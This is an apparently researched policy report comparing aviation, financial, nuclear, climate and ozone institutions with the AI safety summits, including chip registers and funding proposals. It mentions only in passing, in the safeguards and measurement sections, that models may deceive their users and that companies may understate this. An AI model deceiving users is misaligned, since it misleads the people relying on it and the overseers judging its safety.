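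Countries that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. Kyrgyzstan then resolved the safety concern.

The system can still be hard on poorer countries. The FAA judges the regulator and not each airline, so a careful airline may lose its American routes because its home government employs too few inspectors. But that government is a member of ICAO, and its own citizens are safer if foreign aircraft meet the same standards.

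### The grey list

The G7 created the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989, without a treaty. The founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, all of them rich, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). The frontier track that Velasco and colleagues propose for the AI summits would also consist of fifteen countries and a European body. Eleven of the members would be the same, counting the Commission and the EU as one.

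The task force now has about 40 members, but about 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations. In a "mutual evaluation", assessors from other countries examine a country's laws and judge whether they work in practice. If the task force finds serious weaknesses and the government agrees to fix them, the country goes on the grey list. Countries that do not cooperate can go on the black list, which in early 2021 contained only Iran and North Korea.

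Grey-listing works through banks, which face more checks and more risk when they deal with a listed country, even though no transactions are banned. For example, if Ghana were listed, a New York bank that handles dollar payments for a bank in Accra might decide that the account was no longer worth the paperwork. A Ghanaian importer who has never broken a law would then struggle to pay a supplier.

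*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper by IMF staff (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), used data from 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. It estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For an economy that produces $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion a quarter, that would be a drop of roughly $760 million in a quarter.

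Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall at only 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million in the same economy. A lower estimate is to be expected, because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what banks had already done in anticipation. Several older studies found little or no effect. Listing probably reduces inflows, but the IMF figure looks like the high end of the range.

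The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Lagarda and Verastegui found that a country recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after it came off the list, perhaps because banks that have closed accounts are slow to reopen them. They stress that they measured financial flows, so their results cannot show whether listing reduces money laundering.

This gap is serious because critics argue that the list produces compliance mainly on paper. According to research cited by Lagarda and Verastegui, listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial reform while they bear real economic costs. Other researchers have linked listing to lower development aid. In February 2021 the list included nineteen countries and territories, among them Burkina Faso, Cambodia, Jamaica and Uganda. None of the nineteen had helped found the task force. The task force has since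 listed some of its own members, such as Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country.

The task force is the nearest precedent for the export of AI safety standards. A few governments wrote the rules, and others adopted them because their banks needed access to international banking. This pressure is harder to escape than the Brussels effect, since a company can give up European customers more easily than a country can give up international banking. If AI standards were enforced this way, a government worried about a bad rating could comply superficially by opening a safety institute with ten staff, no computing power and no access to any model.

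### The summits beside the three bodies

| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a violator faces | Who has grounds to complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Treaty members and a board of 35 countries | International inspectors | Referral to the UN Security Council | States without nuclear weapons, which have to accept the fullest checks |
| ICAO | 193 member states, through an elected council | ICAO auditors and some national regulators | Lost routes, if other countries restrict flights | Careful airlines from countries with weak regulators |
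| FATF | About 40 members | Assessors from other countries | Grey or black listing, and caution from banks | Poorer countries that had no part in writing the rules |
| AI summits | The host and the governments it invites | Nobody officially | Embarrassment | Governments and groups outside the drafting |

The summits have no treaty behind them, but the FATF also started without one and has considerable power. The summits' greater weakness is that nobody checks compliance or controls access to something violators need, as airlines need foreign airspace and banks need dollar accounts. In AI, the obvious equivalent is the supply of advanced chips.

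### Belfield's plan for an AI agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, builds four institutions around those chips:

- national laws that make developers report very large training runs, and perhaps later get approval for them
- an International AI Agency that would set common safeguards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI
- a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency found compliant
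- an American-led partnership of allies and companies that would train frontier models together

The summits would help develop the safeguards. AI safety institutes would first gain experience by testing models. Governments would then compare the evidence at summits, agree on how much risk was too much and bring their national rules closer together. Inspections of data centres would come last. Belfield also wanted a permanent secretariat to follow up on promises between summits.

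Belfield wrote this in September 2024, when ministers still hoped to have shared risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit. The summits have not yet played the role he proposed for them, though the institutes have made more progress with their joint tests. But he expected the process to take years or decades, and the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

Chips could reasonably play some of the role in enforcing AI agreements that uranium plays in enforcing nuclear ones. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, in data centres that are hard to hide. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies each. A register of the most advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies. Chips also become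 obsolete within a few years, so a country could not easily stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

An inspector could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A reply from a chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer.

| In nuclear safeguards | In AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | A finished model can leave the data centre without the chips that trained it |
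| Significant quantity | A limit on the computation used in training | Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation |
| Seals and cameras | Chip registers, location checks and usage reports | They show where a chip is or whether it is busy, but not what it is computing |
| Inspections of plants | Audits of data centres | Auditors might learn trade secrets |

Belfield sometimes writes as if IAEA safeguards, which are binding, covered the safety of power plants, where the agency's checks are only advisory. This makes his proposal look better supported than it is. He wants an AI agency to enforce standards for whether a model is safe to develop and release, but the IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. Its inspectors can also weigh plutonium, while nobody has a similar way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its users. Nuclear safeguards are therefore a good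 precedent for counting chips, but they offer little support for enforcing safety tests.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The plan by Trager and colleagues draws on ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization. An International AI Organization would certify countries that had adopted minimum standards for frontier AI and could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

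Governments usually have to find the political will each time they want to punish a violator. Under a stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. Members would then restrict trade with violators automatically, and a government that wanted to exempt an ally would have to get the rules changed. The organisation could also inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff to do it. This would help address African critics' objection that many AI rules are written as if every country had a regulator able to enforce them.

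Import bans would be difficult to apply. A customs officer cannot see which model wrote the code in a car's brakes, whereas an airport can tell which airline has landed. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. The bans would also need most large markets to take part, and the current American government opposes global rules for AI. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, it is hard to imagine Europe giving up American software. The FATF has never had to test its power in this way.

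The paper came out in August 2023, less than three months before the Bletchley summit. It recommended that a global summit set milestones for the new regime, and that governments agree on its structure within six months. None of the four summits has done this. Under the plan, national regulators, rather than international inspectors, would examine the leading companies. Microsoft, where two of the twelve authors worked, has an interest in that arrangement, but secrecy is also a legitimate reason for it.

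### Where the likeness fails

Trager and colleagues report that some states probably used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. AI inspectors might see training methods that would be very valuable to a rival company or government. Leaving inspection to the home government protects these secrets, but everyone else must then trust its word. Aviation shows the risk. Foreign regulators largely relied on American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and many grounded it after the second crash in 2019, before the United States did.

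Copying is a bigger problem. An inspector will eventually notice a theft of uranium because there is less of it in the store, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the theft. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one. Controlling chips can therefore slow the creation of dangerous models, but it can do little about those whose weights have already leaked or been published.

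The speed of AI progress makes it hard to set a limit on training computation. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics, yet experts still disagree about the right threshold by a factor of eight. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A year later, Belfield described 10²⁶, a hundred times as much, as the emerging standard. Regulators have to keep raising such a limit or it will cover ordinary models. But better algorithms let developers reach a given dangerous ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower it. Belfield accepts that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if frontier training no longer needed so much concentrated computing power.

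Private ownership seems a weaker objection, since many airlines and most large banks are private too, and governments control them through licences. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that a few companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. The greater difficulty is that AI companies also hold much of the expertise and infrastructure that a regulator would need to judge them.

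The interests of the great powers may matter most to enforcement. All five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons and want to stop others from getting them, which made it easier to agree on strict inspection of everyone else. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so the United States and China would have to accept checks on themselves. An agency that copied the nuclear arrangement would mainly inspect other countries.

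Good behaviour would not necessarily bring China any chips either. Belfield argues that his agreement would at least offer countries under American export controls a way to regain access to them. But those controls exist largely because of rivalry, and Trager and colleagues expect that certification would be required for chip exports but would not guarantee them. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. It would resemble the coalition AI executives proposed in 2026.

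### What the summits could borrow

The summits could adopt ICAO's duty to notify differences without a treaty or inspectors. A government that endorsed a shared safety test would have to say publicly if it did not use the test or had changed it, and explain why. For example, Kenya could report that it had added prompts in Kiswahili, and Britain that it tested a model only after release. This would not force governments to improve their testing, but a ministry relying on foreign results would know how the testing differed from the shared test.

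Governments could also review one another's institutes and regulators, as the FATF's members review one another's banking rules. The Kyrgyz case is a better model for this than the FATF's grey list, because officials there got training along with the criticism. If reviewers published a list of failing countries before those countries had any say in the standard, banks and chip suppliers might start to punish them for not meeting it.

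## What nuclear summits, climate science and the ozone treaty show about lasting influence

Governments have also influenced one another for years through arrangements that did not begin with inspections. At the Nuclear Security Summits, leaders promised to protect or give up material that terrorists could use in a bomb. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes scientific assessments, and its member governments approve the summaries. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer members help poorer ones pay for the change. The nuclear summits ended after six years, but the climate panel and the ozone treaty have each lasted almost four decades.

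### What the nuclear summits delivered

The nuclear summits are the closest match to the AI summits in form. President Barack Obama proposed them in 2009, and leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Fifty-three countries took part, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The meetings were not held under a treaty, and each ended with a statement that every participant had to accept, so its recommendations were voluntary and heavily qualified.

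Leaders at the nuclear summits made their more specific promises separately. A "house gift" was a promise by one country, such as converting a reactor to safer fuel. From 2012 there were also "gift baskets", in which a group of countries made the same promise without waiting for the rest. Countries reported on their progress at the next summit. Thirty countries announced 67 measures in 2010 and completed about 80 per cent of them before the Seoul summit. Ukraine, for example, promised to give up its highly enriched uranium and had removed all of it by 2012.

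The companies' safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul resembled what the nuclear summits called a "gift basket", a joint pledge by a group of countries. Governments at the AI summits have made few promises as specific as a "house gift", the term for a pledge by a single country. Britain could offer one by promising to publish, before the Geneva summit, the date its AI Security Institute got access to each model it had tested.

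The main tallies of what the nuclear summits achieved come from the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) and Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). The White House was counting its own achievements, and the second report came from two groups that favour this kind of work.

| Result | Reported figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium removed or diluted | Enough for over 150 weapons, from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries | About 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material remained worldwide |
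| Countries holding such material | Down from more than 50 to 22 | The decline began before the summits; at least eight participants gave up their stocks during them |
| Ratifications of a 2005 treaty amendment | Five times as many in 2016 as in 2009 | Some countries might have ratified anyway |
| Promises | More than 935 | The White House counted only about 350 |

The amendment is a good example of how summits can speed up ratification. The original treaty mainly protected nuclear material while it crossed borders, and the amendment extended this protection to material in storage and use. It reached the roughly one hundred ratifications it needed just before the last summit, and by 2018 all but six of the 53 summit participants had ratified it. Having to report to one another every two years evidently led leaders to prioritize a bill that their parliaments could easily have delayed.

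The nuclear summits left out military material, although fewer than ten countries have any. In 2014 an analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that many countries with large stocks had not joined the most important "gift baskets" (joint pledges by groups of countries), and that there were no global rules for how secure the material had to be. The AI summits could have the same problem if the countries that promise the most have the least to give up.

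### Russia's withdrawal and the end of the meetings

In November 2014 Russia announced that it would not attend the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Russia said the summits duplicated the work of existing international bodies. Moscow also thought the UN should convene such talks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia pulls out of US-sponsored 2016 Nuclear Security Summit*. People now make both arguments against the AI summits. But Russia had other reasons to leave. Its relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine, and a former American official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* thought Moscow had already decided to wind down nuclear cooperation.

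The withdrawal did less immediate damage than one might expect. Russia had taken back highly enriched uranium from 14 countries, and it kept working with the United States on further removals. The Arms Control Association reports that the two governments helped ship Uzbekistan's last highly enriched uranium out of the country in September 2015. Technical cooperation continued for a time after the political relationship had failed, which is some encouragement for the American and Chinese officials setting up an AI incident channel.

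The damage was greater after the summits ended. Leaders had tired of the meetings and agreed that the one in 2016 would be the last. They approved five action plans to pass the work to the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two international partnerships, and forty countries set up a contact group for the officials who had prepared the summits. Russia had skipped the 2016 summit but still had a seat at the UN and the IAEA. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, writes in an essay published by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that Russia tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

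The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security were supposed to carry on the summits' work. The first, in 2013, drew 125 countries and 34 ministers and produced an agreed declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. The 2024 conference was the first to end without one, after Iran objected to the draft. The Arms Control Association's *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* reports that the conference's two presidents then issued the draft as their own statement, and most governments endorsed it.

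Holgate writes that the countries that repeated the old arguments about money, disarmament and military material at the 2016 conference were essentially the ones that had been most active at the summits, so she does not blame this decline on the larger number of countries. The American government also tried to bring the custom of house gifts to the conference and largely failed. The same governments behaved differently when leaders no longer had to arrive with something to announce, which weakens the argument that a small AI forum would succeed mainly because it is small.

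Many of the results have lasted. The uranium is gone, the amended treaty is binding, and about two dozen training centres opened. About three dozen countries promised to write the IAEA's voluntary security guidance into their national rules, and the agency circulated the promise so that other countries could join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits Welcoming Strangers Bearing Gifts* notes that a global health initiative copied the gift basket. But two years after the last summit, Holgate found that officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

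An AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework, as several did with their promises to pause, whereas Ukraine could not easily have recovered the uranium it gave up. Summit promises about AI are therefore more likely to last once a law or a permanent institution depends on them. The AI summits have already done better than the nuclear ones in one respect, because they continued after their first sponsor, Rishi Sunak, lost office, though partly by changing their subject. The nuclear summits ended while Obama was still president, so they never had to survive a change of leader.

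### How governments approve climate science

The IPCC's 195 member governments first decide whether to produce a report and what it should cover. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors assess published research and do not carry out new studies. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains.

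Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. The long chapters behind it go through a lighter procedure called acceptance, in which governments agree that the chapters are comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating each line, according to the IPCC (2024).

If governments had to approve the sentence "Current safeguards often fail against AI agents", a country with large AI companies might want "can fail" instead of "often fail". Another might ask for a sentence on the benefits of agents. The authors could refuse wording that their evidence did not support, but they would need every government's consent to finish. They might end up with "can fail in some settings", which is true but much less useful to a minister.

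In return, governments find it harder to dismiss the result, because a minister who dislikes a finding has to explain why the country's own delegates approved it. De Pryck (2022) argues in *Governmental Approval* that approval gives governments a sense of ownership and is central to the panel's perceived success. But approval becomes diplomacy when a sentence touches on the climate negotiations, as De Pryck observed in meetings.

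EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes a week of such bargaining in March 2023, in which large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message. Influence can also be less visible. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined government comments on the draft of the panel's latest summary on cutting emissions. They argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the text.

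The two AI assessments give governments much less control.

| | Climate panel | *International AI Safety Report* | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | An elected bureau, from nominations | Britain chose the chair, who leads a team of researchers | The Secretary-General proposed 40 and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Governments' part in the text | Review drafts and approve the summary | Nominees comment on drafts | No approval of findings |
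| Pace | Six to seven years for a full assessment | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between |
| Basis for continuing | A permanent intergovernmental body | Government support, with no founding treaty | A General Assembly resolution |

A six-year assessment of AI begun after the Bletchley summit would appear in November 2029, more than three years after the Hugging Face breach. Approving a full report line by line, on the climate panel's timetable, would be too slow for AI.

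The AI reports' speed has a political drawback, because no government has to defend their findings. The United States left the advisory panel of the second *International AI Safety Report* and voted against the UN Panel's members, so its officials can treat both bodies' conclusions as other people's opinions. A workable compromise might be for the experts to publish first and for governments to say at the next summit or Global Dialogue whether they accept the report as balanced. A government that refused would have to do so openly, but it could not delay or change the report.

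Even full approval does not make governments act. Global carbon dioxide emissions are higher today than when the climate panel published its first assessment in 1990. The panel has had a lasting influence on agenda-setting, or how governments describe the problem, but much less on how quickly they deal with it.

### Why the ozone treaty could keep changing

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits each country's consumption of listed chemicals, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, imported 20 and exported 30 therefore consumed 90. Under the rules for richer countries, it could consume no more than 22.5 tonnes a year from 1994 and none from 1996, apart from uses that members agreed were essential.

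Those limits are much stricter than the ones governments accepted in 1987, when they planned only to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. At least every four years, the treaty's members review the limits with help from expert panels on science, the environment, technology and economics. They try to agree on tighter limits by consensus. If that fails, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limits bind every member, normally six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify them.

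Adding new chemicals to the treaty requires a formal amendment, which takes longer. In 2016 members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in cooling that warm the climate. Ten years later, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified that amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Still, the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all ratifying members with a first target had met it, and that world production of HFCs peaked in 2023.

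An AI agreement would need something like the faster procedure, because governments could not negotiate a new treaty each time a limit on training computation became outdated. The double majority would also give countries without frontier companies a real vote on changes, although countries with such companies might refuse to join on those terms.

The ozone treaty penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to ban exports too. But the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* includes an exemption for non-members that could show they met the limits, so a government could keep trading without joining. That seems fairer than requiring a country to join before anyone considers its record.

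### The fund, and what an AI fund would pay for

Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the early limits, and from 1991 the Multilateral Fund paid their "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory planned to spend $2 million on new equipment, and equipment that avoided CFCs cost $2.6 million, the fund could pay the $600,000 difference. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts its grants so far at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries.

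The ozone treaty's fund addresses much of the complaint about imposed standards. Guatemalan exporters have to bear the cost of EU rules themselves, whereas under the treaty richer members pay, and a balanced committee of richer and developing countries supervises the spending. If the money is inadequate, a developing country can notify the other members that it cannot comply, and they must meet to discuss the problem before starting proceedings against it.

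Governments agreed to create the fund three years after the treaty, so it does not show who wrote the first rules. China and India joined the treaty only after that agreement. They had a strong bargaining position because they could have made enough CFCs to undo much of other countries' progress. A country that only buys AI models from abroad has much less to bargain with.

The money can also run short. The treaty's experts estimated a need of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Ozone Secretariat calls this "adequate", but it is at most 57 per cent of the estimated need. The budget for the previous three years was $965 million, according to the Multilateral Fund. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says the United States had argued that the previous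 budget was too high.

An AI fund on this model would pay a health ministry's extra costs of meeting a safety standard, such as tests in local languages, repeat tests after each update, and staff to receive and investigate incident reports. It would not pay for the ministry's chatbot or data centre.

Some of this would be cheap. Suppose a standard required 1,000 test prompts in each of 50 African languages, and that each prompt cost $15 to write and check and each answer cost $5 for a fluent speaker to judge. The prompts would cost $750,000. Judging one model would cost $250,000, or $1 million a year if its developer updated it four times. The first year's total of $1.75 million is less than 1 per cent of what the ozone fund will have per year. Regulators and courts would cost far more, and donors would argue about which part of a regulator's budget was an extra cost of AI safety.

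An AI fund would also need an agreed standard, because without one nobody can calculate the extra cost of compliance. Current AI, the foundation launched at the Paris summit, does not pay countries to comply with any standard.

Donors' self-interest might also shape the spending. Rich countries paid to replace CFCs in Chinese refrigerators because the chemicals would have damaged the ozone layer over Europe and America too. For the same reason, they would probably pay to stop criminals running dangerous models from Accra before they paid to stop a clinic there mistranslating "antibiotics". Unless African governments had a real say in the spending, such a fund would reproduce the priorities that Orembo and other African critics object to.

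### Which conditions the AI summits have

| Condition | Nuclear summits | Climate panel | Ozone treaty | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of success | Yes: material removed, treaties ratified | For warming, but not for the panel's own influence | Yes: tonnes of each chemical | No |
| Money | National budgets, with help for some removals | Voluntary contributions from governments | A dedicated fund | Hosts' budgets, and Current AI for public-interest projects |
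| Standing body | None of their own | Yes | Yes | No secretariat, but a network of institutes |
| Shared interest among rivals | Yes, though political cooperation broke down | Limited | Strong | Some, mainly in avoiding accidents and misuse |

The lack of a measure may be the hardest gap to fill. The ozone treaty's measure works well partly because scientists can check it without permission. Governments report how much of the gas HFC-23 they release, but atmospheric measurements show more than those reports can explain, and in November 2026 members asked for further analysis. AI has no comparable independent check, so if a company understates how often its model deceives users, outsiders may not find out unless they can test the model themselves. Summits could at least count simpler things, such as how many frontier models outsiders tested before release, or how many languages have a separate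 published safety score.

Rivals share some interests in AI. Neither the United States nor China gains if AI helps a criminal group make a biological weapon. But they also compete to build the most capable models. In the ozone negotiations, by contrast, no great power thought its security depended on having better refrigerants than its rivals.

A standing body looks especially important, since the climate panel and the ozone treaty both have one and the nuclear summits did not. But the causation could run the other way, because governments tend to set up a permanent secretariat for work they already intend to continue, and the leaders at the nuclear summits chose to stop holding them.

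### How far to trust the comparisons

A sceptic can reply that people choose whichever precedent suits their conclusion. For example, Velasco and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol in favour of a clearly defined scope, but supporters of the UN could cite its 198 members, critics of exported standards its fund, and supporters of a coalition its trade bans. All of them would be describing the treaty correctly, and nobody can test which of these features mattered, because the treaty can't be repeated without one of them.

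This choice of examples also favours bodies that people remember. A series of ministerial meetings that lapsed after two statements rarely becomes a precedent. The ozone treaty had advantages that its imitators cannot copy, including a short list of chemicals and manufacturers who could develop substitutes.

Copying the Montreal Protocol's narrow scope is no reason to expect an AI forum to succeed. The nuclear summits also had a narrow scope, and they ended after four meetings. Even Montreal's history only partly supports the claim that a narrow scope leads to success. Its members started with a few chemicals and later added many more, including HFCs, which they control because they warm the climate.

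Claims that something is impossible are easier to test, because one counterexample disproves them. The nuclear summits helped get bomb material out of several countries, contrary to some critics' claim that summits without legal force produce only words. The ozone treaty's members have repeatedly been quick to tighten technical rules, which other critics say a body open to every government cannot do.

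A comparison is also more trustworthy when the explanation does not depend on the subject. Iran could block the 2024 nuclear declaration because the conference required consensus, and any government could do the same at an AI summit with that rule. Gift baskets avoided this problem by letting willing countries go ahead without the others, and they would work the same way for a promise about testing AI models.
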